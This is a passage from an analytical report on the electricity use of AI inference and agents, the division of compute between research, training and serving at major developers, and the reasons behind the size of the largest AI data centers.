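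In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query for the most capable models at large scale, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They concluded that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because those estimates assumed conditions unlike those of a busy service, such as running one request at a time, which gives up the savings from batching.

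An earlier version of *Energy Use of AI Inference*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, put the median at 0.34 Wh per query and estimated that a service handling a billion queries a day would use 0.8 GWh a day, or a mean of 0.8 Wh per query. That mean was more than twice the median even before the researchers added long reasoning queries. If the same ratio held for the Gemini app, its mean would be about 0.56 Wh per query.

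Companies have disclosed little since then. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* in August 2026 that Anthropic had published no energy figures per prompt or per token. The International Energy Agency (IEA) still relied on the 2025 figures from Google and Altman in its 2026 report, according to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*. In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, which estimates the energy use of models that outsiders can't measure, still based its Gemini estimates on Google's study.

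### Reasoning, images and agents

Longer text takes more energy, but the amounts are still small. Ritchie combines the IEA's benchmark figures with an allowance for the rest of the data center and gets about 0.1 Wh for a medium text query and up to 0.6 Wh for a long one.

Reasoning raises the figure by more. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a query with 15 times as many tokens as usual takes 4.32 Wh, about 13 times the median. Yang and Armour measured the energy used by the chips alone and found that models that solved more than 80 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer. Letting models write longer answers could raise their scores, but it took up to 6.1 times as much energy.

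Image and video generation are the largest gap in the evidence. Google's study excludes them, and Ritchie found no figures for them in the IEA's report. She expects video to take more energy per task than text, but without data on the energy per video or the number of videos, nobody outside the companies can say how much video adds to the total.

Data on agents are better because the programs keep records on the user's computer. An agent calls the model again every time it runs a command or reads a file. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) used such records to estimate the electricity consumption of his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He worked out the energy per token for each kind of token from an estimate for a typical chat query, then multiplied by the number of each kind in his sessions. His median session made 24 model calls, processed 592,000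 tokens and used about 41 Wh.

Hausfather applied three published sets of energy figures to records of his own AI use over eight weeks in mid-2026. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. His central estimate is 170 kWh in total, or about 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290 Wh). At Google's figure for a median chat prompt, the same prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

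Each of his prompts processed nearly 3,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat exchange but used only about 600 times as much energy, because about 96 percent of the tokens were earlier text that the model read from its cache. Only 0.4 percent were new output. Dividing all the energy by the number of output tokens gives about 48 joules per token, near the top of the 1.5 to 60 joules that Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide output implies.

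The token counts were measured, but the energy per token was estimated partly from prices. Hausfather assumed that reading a token from the cache takes 10 percent of the energy of processing a new one, because AI companies charge about 10 percent of the price. Wickham (2026) similarly assumed in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* that energy rises in proportion to cost. But price is an imperfect guide to energy use, since Sustainable AI Group estimated that the cheaper of two models used more energy in about one of every five comparisons.

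Sustainable AI Group's own estimate for agents is lower. It found that a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy agent session used more than 100 times as much. The group compared whole sessions, while Hausfather compared single prompts and describes himself as a much heavier user than most. All of these estimates put the energy use of an agent's task at roughly 10 to 1,000 times that of a chat prompt.

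### Two sums

A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each use 240 MWh, and

240 MWh ÷ 24 hours = 10 MW.

The second sum is for a training run that draws 100 MW for 90 days:

100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 216,000 MWh, or 216 GWh.

At 0.24 Wh each, 900 billion prompts would use that much energy. A service handling a billion prompts a day would take almost two and a half years to use that much.

The power used for serving depends almost entirely on the kind of request, so the first sum alone would wrongly suggest that serving is a minor user of power. The next table shows how the result varies for a billion requests a day.

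| Request | Energy each | Average power | Source of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 10 MW | Google's measurement |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 14 MW | Altman's statement |
| Mixed queries | 0.8 Wh | 33 MW | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Mixed queries, 10% of them long | 1.8 Wh | 75 MW | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Long reasoning query | 4.32 Wh | 180 MW | Oviedo and colleagues |
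| Coding agent session | 41 Wh | 1,700 MW | Couch |
| Heavy user's prompt to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 6,300 MW | Hausfather |

The last two rows are hypothetical, since a billion agent tasks a day would be about one for every eight people on Earth. But even 100 million of Hausfather's prompts a day would draw an average of 625 MW. Four months of serving agents at that rate would use more than eight times as much electricity as the 100 MW training run.

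### Why developers still need gigawatts

OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, 190 times the 10 MW in the first calculation. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion queries a day, based on Ritchie's comparison with Google searches. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, serving them would take about 35 MW on average, less than 2 percent of OpenAI's capacity.

According to Ritchie, the IEA estimates that data centers dedicated to AI used 155 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025. Ten billion text queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, about 2 percent of that. Final training runs don't account for the rest, since even Grok 4's reportedly used only 0.31 terawatt-hours.

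Reasoning accounts for part of the gap at OpenAI. In Oviedo and colleagues' scenario, where a tenth of ChatGPT's queries are long, its 2.5 billion daily queries would draw an average of about 190 MW. Only OpenAI knows the actual share of long queries, but even if every query took 4.32 Wh, the average would be only 450 MW.

Reserve capacity for busy hours can multiply the power needed for serving by two or three, but not by fifty. If servers averaged 32 percent of their rated power, the low estimate for serving, an average load of 190 MW would require about 590 MW of capacity. That is less than a third of OpenAI's total, and it probably counts some idle time twice, since the Microsoft researchers had already allowed for partly used chips. Google's study suggests a smaller effect, because idle machines accounted for only a tenth of the energy per prompt.

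Agents could account for the rest, but probably did not yet in 2025. Hausfather's average day of agent use took about 3 kWh, so ten million people with his habits would draw 1.25 GW. But his records are from mid-2026, and few people work as he does. Growing use of agents better explains the sites that companies are now building than the capacity OpenAI had in 2025.

Ritchie's preferred explanation for the worldwide gap is AI that people use without asking for it, such as summaries in search results, social media feeds, advertising and translation. This fits Google and Meta, which run such services for billions of people. It explains less at OpenAI, whose main products are a chatbot, agents and access to its models for other companies. Sums based on ChatGPT's queries leave out the requests that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models.

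Research compute could take up much of what remains. OpenAI's 1.9 GW could power nineteen 100 MW training runs at once, and final training runs are only a small part of research compute. Unlike serving, research isn't limited by the number of users and can keep chips busy at night.

### Why cheaper tokens have not lowered the total

The electricity used for serving is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token, and the number of tokens has been growing quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. Google would have had to cut its average energy per token by 85 percent over that year to keep its electricity use for this work constant.

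Traffic from companies and developers who connect their own software to Google's models has also grown fast, from 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 (PYMNTS, *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*) to nearly 32 billion a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is a 4.6-fold increase, while the number of people using the Gemini app grew by a little more than half. So much of the growth must come from software that sends more and longer requests rather than from more people asking questions.

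A 33-fold saving would more than offset a 6.7-fold rise in tokens. But Google's 33-fold figure is for the median chat prompt up to May 2025, and the saving on long prompts, agents and large models may have been much smaller. *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* (Gomes, 2025) reports that Google's data centers used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Savings per prompt didn't reduce the company's total, but we can't tell from this figure how much AI added, because it covers all of Google's services.

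Developers also use some of the savings to run more capable models. In Sustainable AI Group's comparison of closed models, newer ones didn't use less energy than older ones for the same tasks, and the most capable tiers used nearly four times as much as the lightweight ones. Better chips and software may therefore do little to reduce energy use for people who always choose the newest large model.

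In a scenario from Oviedo and colleagues, energy use would rise from 0.8 to 1.8 GWh a day if 10% of one billion daily queries were long. Improvements to models, software and chips would then bring it down to 0.9 GWh, so the small share of long queries would cancel the large efficiency gain.

Hausfather sees the growth as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper and so increases total consumption. He calculates that his eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kWh on hardware from 2020, instead of 170 kWh, but he might not have done the work at all if it had used that much energy. Falling costs are unlikely to be the only cause, since models can also do tasks that they couldn't do at any price a few years ago. Token counts don't show how much each of these contributed to the growth.

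Hausfather's records allow a rough estimate of Google's serving load. Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, a million times the 3.2 billion in his records. At the same energy per token, Google would use about 170 GWh a month, an average of 236 MW, or between 97 and 458 MW across his range. The true figure could be lower because Google sends much of its traffic to small models, or higher because a smaller share of its tokens may come from the cache. Even the top of the range is less than half the capacity of one of the largest sites.

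## How is AI computing divided between training, research and serving?

In 2025, the leading developers probably split their computing roughly evenly between research and serving. OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its computing budget on research in 2024 and closer to half in 2025. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its budget on research in 2025. Only a small part of this research compute went to the final training runs of released models.

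Developers don't publish how many chips they use for training, research and serving, so most of the evidence is about spending. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies, so the split in their bills roughly matches the split in chip time. The bills are a weaker guide to electricity use, because servers that answer users probably draw less power on average than servers in a training run.

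### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

The estimate for 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on inference. The reports also listed $1 billion for research computing, one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion and brings training and research together to $5 billion, or 74 percent of the total. The guess has little effect on the result, since a three-year period would raise the share only to 77 percent. A bigger weakness is that the figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

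*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes AI computing in 2025 as split roughly evenly between serving on one side and training and research on the other. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) explains the serving half using OpenAI's finances. OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion and reportedly kept 33 percent of it after paying for inference, so inference cost about $8.8 billion, or 54 percent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing.

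OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If each year's split between serving and research applied to the capacity at the end of that year, serving grew from about 0.16 GW to 0.95 GW during 2025, while research grew from 0.44 GW to 0.95 GW. Most of the capacity added that year would then have gone to serving.

A serving capacity of 0.95 GW is well above the 0.59 GW that ChatGPT's queries might need if a tenth of them were long. Other companies' use of OpenAI's models probably accounts for some of the difference. Video accounts for little of it, since Sevilla and colleagues estimate that Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, cost about $250 million to run in late 2025, or 3 percent of the year's inference spending.

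These figures leave out the computers that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total, and at most 50 percent. Since all of that is serving, including it would change an even split to 60 percent serving with the central estimate and 67 percent with the highest.

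### What the audited accounts add

OpenAI's audited accounts seem to contradict an even split. According to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025 and $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue", where companies normally record the cost of running their product.

| Line in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
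|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Total | $12.48 billion | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion |

Research and development is 72 percent of the first two lines combined, but both lines include costs other than computing, and the research line includes pay. OpenAI gave employees about $6 billion in shares in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that salaries and benefits averaged about $430,000 for some 3,500 people late in the year. If researchers received 60 percent of the shares, salaries and benefits, their pay came to about $4.5 billion. Subtracting that and the payments to Microsoft leaves about $4 billion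 of the research line for other cloud companies and all other expenses.

OpenAI's cost of revenue probably includes a payment to Microsoft that is unrelated to chips. The payment is reportedly about 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, which would have been $2.6 billion in 2025, and the usual accounting rules count it as cost of revenue. The 2024 figures are consistent with its inclusion. Twenty percent of that year's $3.7 billion in revenue is $0.74 billion, and adding the $1.8 billion reported for inference gives $2.54 billion, close to the $2.65 billion cost of revenue in the accounts.

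For 2025, the same subtraction leaves $4.9 billion, close to the $4.5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on serving paying customers alone. Serving free users reportedly cost about another $4 billion, so most of the free-user cost must be recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

Sevilla and colleagues think that OpenAI books the cost of its free service under sales and marketing, because the service is the company's main advertisement. Sales and marketing cost $2 billion in the first half of 2025, compared with an audited $1.11 billion in all of 2024. They were working from a reported 2024 figure of $300 million, so the jump they were explaining was smaller than they thought.

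The payments to Microsoft are a stronger reason for doubt. Microsoft received only $0.53 billion under sales and marketing, so if free users' computing were recorded there, other cloud companies would have had to supply the remaining $3.5 billion or so. Excluding its revenue share, Microsoft received about $14.6 billion in total, which leaves only $1.7 billion of the reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for other companies. Sales and marketing could therefore include at most about $2.2 billion of free users' computing, and the rest may be under research and development.

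The accounts therefore narrow the range for research's share of the cloud bill but don't give an exact figure. Research took at least 65 percent if everything Microsoft received for research and development paid for research compute, and 46 percent if inference really cost $8.8 billion. It is fair to call the split roughly even, though research may have taken more than half.

### Anthropic

The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and expected revenue of $4.5 billion that year, with a gross margin of 40 percent. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that inference cost the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, which makes the split 60 percent research and 40 percent serving.

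The $6.8 billion total is consistent with other figures. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, and $6.8 billion is 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. The filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, made public in October 2026, also fits the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025, which would leave about $4.5 billion for the second half. That is $2.2 billion a quarter, between the $1.2 billion a quarter of early 2025 and the $3.3 billion of early 2026. These checks do not test the split, which depends on the reported margin and on what Anthropic counted as training.

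The filing doesn't show how Anthropic's compute spending was split in 2026, because it reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year. Anthropic also tracks revenue divided by spending on compute, which was a little over two in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), but that ratio combines research with serving. Multiplying the number of tokens processed for customers by the cost per token would give the cost of serving, but the filing includes neither figure (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*).

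Anthropic's 2025 margin can't be carried forward to the second quarter. At the 2025 rate of 60 cents of inference per dollar of revenue, the quarter's $11.6 billion of revenue would have required $7.0 billion of inference, but Anthropic's whole compute expense was $5.6 billion. Serving therefore cost less than 48 cents per dollar of revenue, and probably much less, since some of the compute expense paid for research.

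Spending also became a less accurate measure of chip time later in the year. Anthropic's compute costs rose 77 percent in the third quarter, to about $9.9 billion. That included $5 billion of short-term computing, which bought fewer chip-hours per dollar because its prices were well above those in the company's long-term contracts.

### Final training runs are a minority of research compute

OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and produced only a handful of models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of released models' final runs with total research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

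| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

At OpenAI, final runs were about 7 percent of all computing once inference is included.

Denain and Wu calculated the cost of most final runs from their training compute:

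cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million on chips that run at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying utilization and price over wide ranges. They matched each period of spending with the models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development months before its release.

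Epoch AI used a different method for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, because the size of its cluster was better known than its FLOP. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per GPU. Values in the middle of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million, most of the $480 million that OpenAI's final training runs cost in total.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because the research spending in the denominator still includes work on Hailuo.

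The researchers also asked whether companies behind the frontier can skip much of the experimentation by learning from the leaders. If they can, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

All three shares are of spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers look for errors, so final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Even if final runs used chips twice as efficiently as other research, their share at OpenAI would rise only from about 10 percent of spending to about 18 percent of FLOP.

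### Why training and inference might stay of similar size

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* opens with the observation that a year of serving at OpenAI took about as much compute as training one model, though there is no obvious reason the two should match. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference.

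The proposed explanation is that computing for training and computing for inference can substitute for each other. A developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, so that it performs as well as a larger model and takes less computing to run. The developer can also use less computing for training and more for inference, for example by having the model write out its reasoning or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Epoch AI draws on a 2023 survey of such techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson, who concluded that each one can cut computing about tenfold on one side in exchange for increasing it somewhat more than tenfold on the other.

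Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it increases training compute to 10 units and cuts inference to 10, users get the same quality for 20 units instead of 101. A developer that used 100 units for training and 1 for inference could save just as much by doing the reverse. A developer that wants to minimize its costs therefore ends up near an even split.

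The exchange rate doesn't have to be one to one. If multiplying training compute by 10ᵇ lets the developer divide inference compute by 10ᵃ, the cheapest mix satisfies

b × training = a × inference,

which makes training's share of the total a ÷ (a + b). At that point, a small increase in training costs exactly as much as it saves on inference. If ten times the training saves a hundred times the inference, then a is 2, b is 1, and two-thirds of the compute should go to training. To make one side ten times as large as the other, the exchange rate would have to be 10 to 1 or 1 to 10.

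The techniques in the survey are far from that. Training small models on extra text can cut inference compute by a factor of about 10^0.7 while raising training compute by a factor of 10^1.2, which implies a training share of 37 percent. Generating many answers that take little compute to check raises inference compute by a factor of 10⁶ and saves a factor of 10³ in training, which implies 67 percent. These shares rest on the simplifying assumption that the exchange rate is constant over each technique's whole range.

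The records of five company-periods test the prediction.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.5 to 10.6 billion | $5.7 to 8.8 billion | 35 to 54% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
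| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI and Anthropic are well within the range that the argument allows, and MiniMax roughly fits. Z.ai is outside it, because it spent 20 times as much on research as on serving.

However, the argument concerns the cost of training a model compared with the cost of running it, and most research compute goes to experiments, so serving should be compared with final training runs alone. OpenAI's serving in 2024 cost almost four times as much as its final runs. A year of serving at the 2025 rate would cost about 1.6 times as much as the final runs at MiniMax, and about 0.7 times as much at Z.ai. At all three companies, the two costs are within a factor of four of each other.

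That is still weak support for the mechanism, because a prediction that allows tenfold differences is easy to meet. Growing companies also spend heavily on research because they are using investors' money to develop next year's models while they still have few customers. This explains Z.ai's ratio better than any trade-off does, and it suggests that the serving share will rise as revenue catches up, as it did at OpenAI.

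Epoch AI lists several ways the argument could fail. The most plausible is that developers run out of ways to make inference cheaper and still face more demand than training can offset. Developers also have reason to favor inference because they can't know in advance how much people will use a model and because computing gets cheaper over time. The use of software agents has grown since then, which makes the first possibility more realistic because agents could push inference demand well past what more training can offset.

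### The rest of the world's AI chips

The leading developers probably used less than half of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the total capacity that five of them used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
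| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers used a total of 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Companies had bought about 20 million by then, but some weren't yet running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the developers used just over half. Their share was therefore probably under half, but this isn't certain.

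A company that owns many AI chips may use only some of them to build frontier models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing, more than any other company. According to Epoch AI, about half of this goes to Google's cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and serves Gemini to companies. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's own services, such as the systems that recommend videos. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that it divided them about evenly between frontier models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

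Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of the remaining chips. Likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies that run downloadable models such as DeepSeek's, and developers of models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Much of this use is inference, and little of it would show up in the accounts of OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI computing is likely to grow. Together they had 15 to 20 percent of the computing in operation at the end of 2025, and outside forecasts gave each of them 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If they started at 20 percent and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would reach 40 percent in two and a half years. How they divide their chips between training, research and serving would then affect the worldwide split much more than it does now.

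### An estimate for the United States

The only national figure for this split comes from the June 2026 study for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in which Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35 percent of the power used by American AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20 percent in 2030. They based these shares on information from the market research firm Omdia, not on measurements. They also count AI servers without specialized chips entirely as inference, reasoning that these servers are too slow to train most models.

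The 35 percent is much lower than the research share at OpenAI in 2024, but both can be right. If the five developers use 38 percent of all AI computing and devote 60 percent of it to research, that research is 23 percent of the total. Everyone else would then need to use only about a fifth of their computing for training to bring the overall share to 35 percent. This is a rough check that mixes figures from different years and countries.

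Smith and colleagues use the shares to average how busy AI servers are, which treats them as shares of capacity. The shares of electricity are different. By the study's assumptions for 2030, training servers average about 70 percent of their rated power and inference servers about 32 percent. A fifth of the capacity would therefore use about 35 percent of the electricity:

0.2 × 70 ÷ (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 32) = 0.35.

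## Is training the reason the largest sites are so large?

Training explains the size of the first large AI clusters well, but it explains only part of the size of today's largest sites. In late 2024, xAI used essentially every chip at its first Memphis site for a single training run. Two years later, the largest sites had five or six times the power of the largest training run whose size is known, and some of their owners were renting computing capacity to competitors or using it to serve customers.

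### The largest sites and how fast they have grown

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by IT power with about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. Its later update moved Colossus 2 into first place. Epoch AI then listed these five at the top:

| Site | Used by | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
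| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 led in computing power even before the update, because its Nvidia Blackwell chips do about 50 percent more arithmetic per megawatt than New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips.

Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten observations. When it varied the estimates at random to allow for errors, 90 percent of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The rest of the growth in computing, a factor of about 1.4 a year, came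 from chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

Companies plan to roughly double the power record by 2028. Epoch AI projects 2,263 MW of IT power at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, 1,925 MW at New Carlisle, 1,750 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico and 1,632 MW at Meta's Hyperion. It projects 1,531 MW at Colossus 2 in 2027. These projections can change a lot. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to return the computing record to its trend in late 2027 with more than 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Its *AI data centers updates* reports that the projection was cut to 2.25 million in October.

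### What the owners built them for

The usual explanation for the size of these sites is that a synchronous training run needs all its chips on one fast network, while copies of a finished model can serve users from many separate buildings. Epoch AI therefore considers frontier training a key driver of the size of the largest data centers, and thinks inference is well suited to using power from many places. On this view, a company that only wanted to serve users would have little reason to look for a gigawatt of power at one site.

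Some owners have said they built for training. When xAI opened Colossus 1 in September 2024, Elon Musk called it "the most powerful AI training system in the world", according to Fortune (2024). xAI had designed the site to train its Grok model, which only paying subscribers of the social network X could use at the time. xAI is unlikely to have installed 100,000 H100s to serve such a limited audience. Musk later said that over 230,000 GPUs at the site were training Grok, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*.

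*Amazon's Constellation of Compute* reports that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company may use all of New Carlisle's processing power to build a single system. But the site was also meant for running models. According to the technology news site OODAloop, Amazon built it exclusively to train and run Anthropic's models.

The best evidence that training is the reason Microsoft's Fairwater sites are so large is the dedicated fiber link between Wisconsin and Atlanta. A Microsoft manager described the linked sites as supporting one job, and serving wouldn't need such a link. At Abilene, the evidence is OpenAI's use of the site, which includes training GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs.

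These statements show that the owners wanted large, closely linked clusters. They give much less evidence about why a site should have a gigawatt instead of 300 MW. Owners may also describe the same site differently as their business changes. In May 2026, when SpaceXAI was leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) described the site as a system for training, fine-tuning, inference and high-performance computing.

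### Other reasons to build a large site

A large site can run many unrelated jobs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. But GPT-4 is an old model, and 23 such runs would take about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, a little less than the single run for Grok 4. Lee also expected Fairwater Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027, or about nine the size of Grok 4's.

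Developers have plenty of smaller experiments to fill such a site, and even large runs can share one. Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* reproduces a social media post that lists seven models in training at Colossus 2 at once. One is Imagine V2, and the other six have between 1 and 10 trillion weights. Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* gives the same list, but the evidence is thin because Basenor is a vendor with a blog and Band Protocol's page only collects posts. If the list is right, training kept the site busy although no single run needed all of it.

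Land and power also favor large sites, whatever the chips are used for. IFP, a think tank that studies technology policy, cites a survey in which data center professionals ranked the availability and price of power as the two most important factors in choosing a site. A company that finds a place with plenty of power has good reason to use as much of it as it can, because it can spread the cost of the substation, the transmission line and much of the planning over more chips. New Carlisle covers about 1,200 acres of rural Indiana. For its Memphis site, xAI built its own gas plant of about 1.2 GW across the state line in Mississippi, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Chips have to be near such a plant to use its power without the grid.

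These economies of scale help explain why a company would serve users from a large site, but not why it would wait for one. Large grid connections take years to arrange, and a company that only served users could start sooner with several smaller connections.

The growth of the developers may matter more. If OpenAI reaches 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, as outsiders forecast, Abilene's 824 MW will be about a sixth of its capacity. A company with several gigawatts of chips can fill a site of this size even if no single job needs all of it.

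An owner with large outside customers also has reason to build more computing capacity than its own training needs. Epoch AI writes that SpaceX has overhauled its business model to rent out some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX from May to October 2026 cover up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini. That is about two and a half times the $48.7 billion that Epoch AI estimates the two Memphis sites had cost by the summer of 2026, though the rent also pays for electricity and operation and may cover chips that SpaceX hasn't installed yet.

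### Training runs compared with their sites

If a site was sized for one training run, that run should have used most of its chips. Few developers disclose enough to check this, but Colossus 1 and Abilene allow a comparison.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists 100,000 H100s and 139 MW of IT power at the site in September 2024. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s, so the run needed the whole site at its September 2024 size. By February 2025, xAI had doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs and 278 MW, and reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs".

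Abilene had about 101,000 GB200 GPUs from December 2025 until May 2026, when OpenAI's share of the project doubled. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but did not say when it trained the model, so the training run could have used nearly the whole site or about half of it.

| Job | GPUs in the job | GPUs at the site | IT power of the site | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, from late 2024 | at least 100,000 | 100,000 | 139 MW | all |
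| xAI's jobs in February 2025 | more than 150,000 | 200,000 | 278 MW | at least 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra, if it ran before late May 2026 | more than 100,000 | about 101,000 | 206 MW | nearly all |
| GPT-6 Astra, if it ran in summer 2026 | more than 100,000 | about 202,000 | 421 MW | about half |

So far, this supports the training explanation, but Abilene kept growing. By November 2026 it had about 403,000 GPUs, four times as many as OpenAI has said it used for Astra. OpenAI had planned this size well before the run. In August 2025, EPRI described a planned 1.2 GW site in Abilene with 400,000 Blackwell GPUs. Either OpenAI expected to need much larger runs soon, or it wanted most of the chips for other work.

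The gap is wider at the very largest sites. The IT equipment for 100,000 GB200s needs about 209 MW, a fifth of New Carlisle's capacity and a sixth of Colossus 2's. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the training run that draws the most power in Epoch AI's database of models. In August 2026 the highest figure was still a little over 100 MW, while Colossus 2 had 946 MW.

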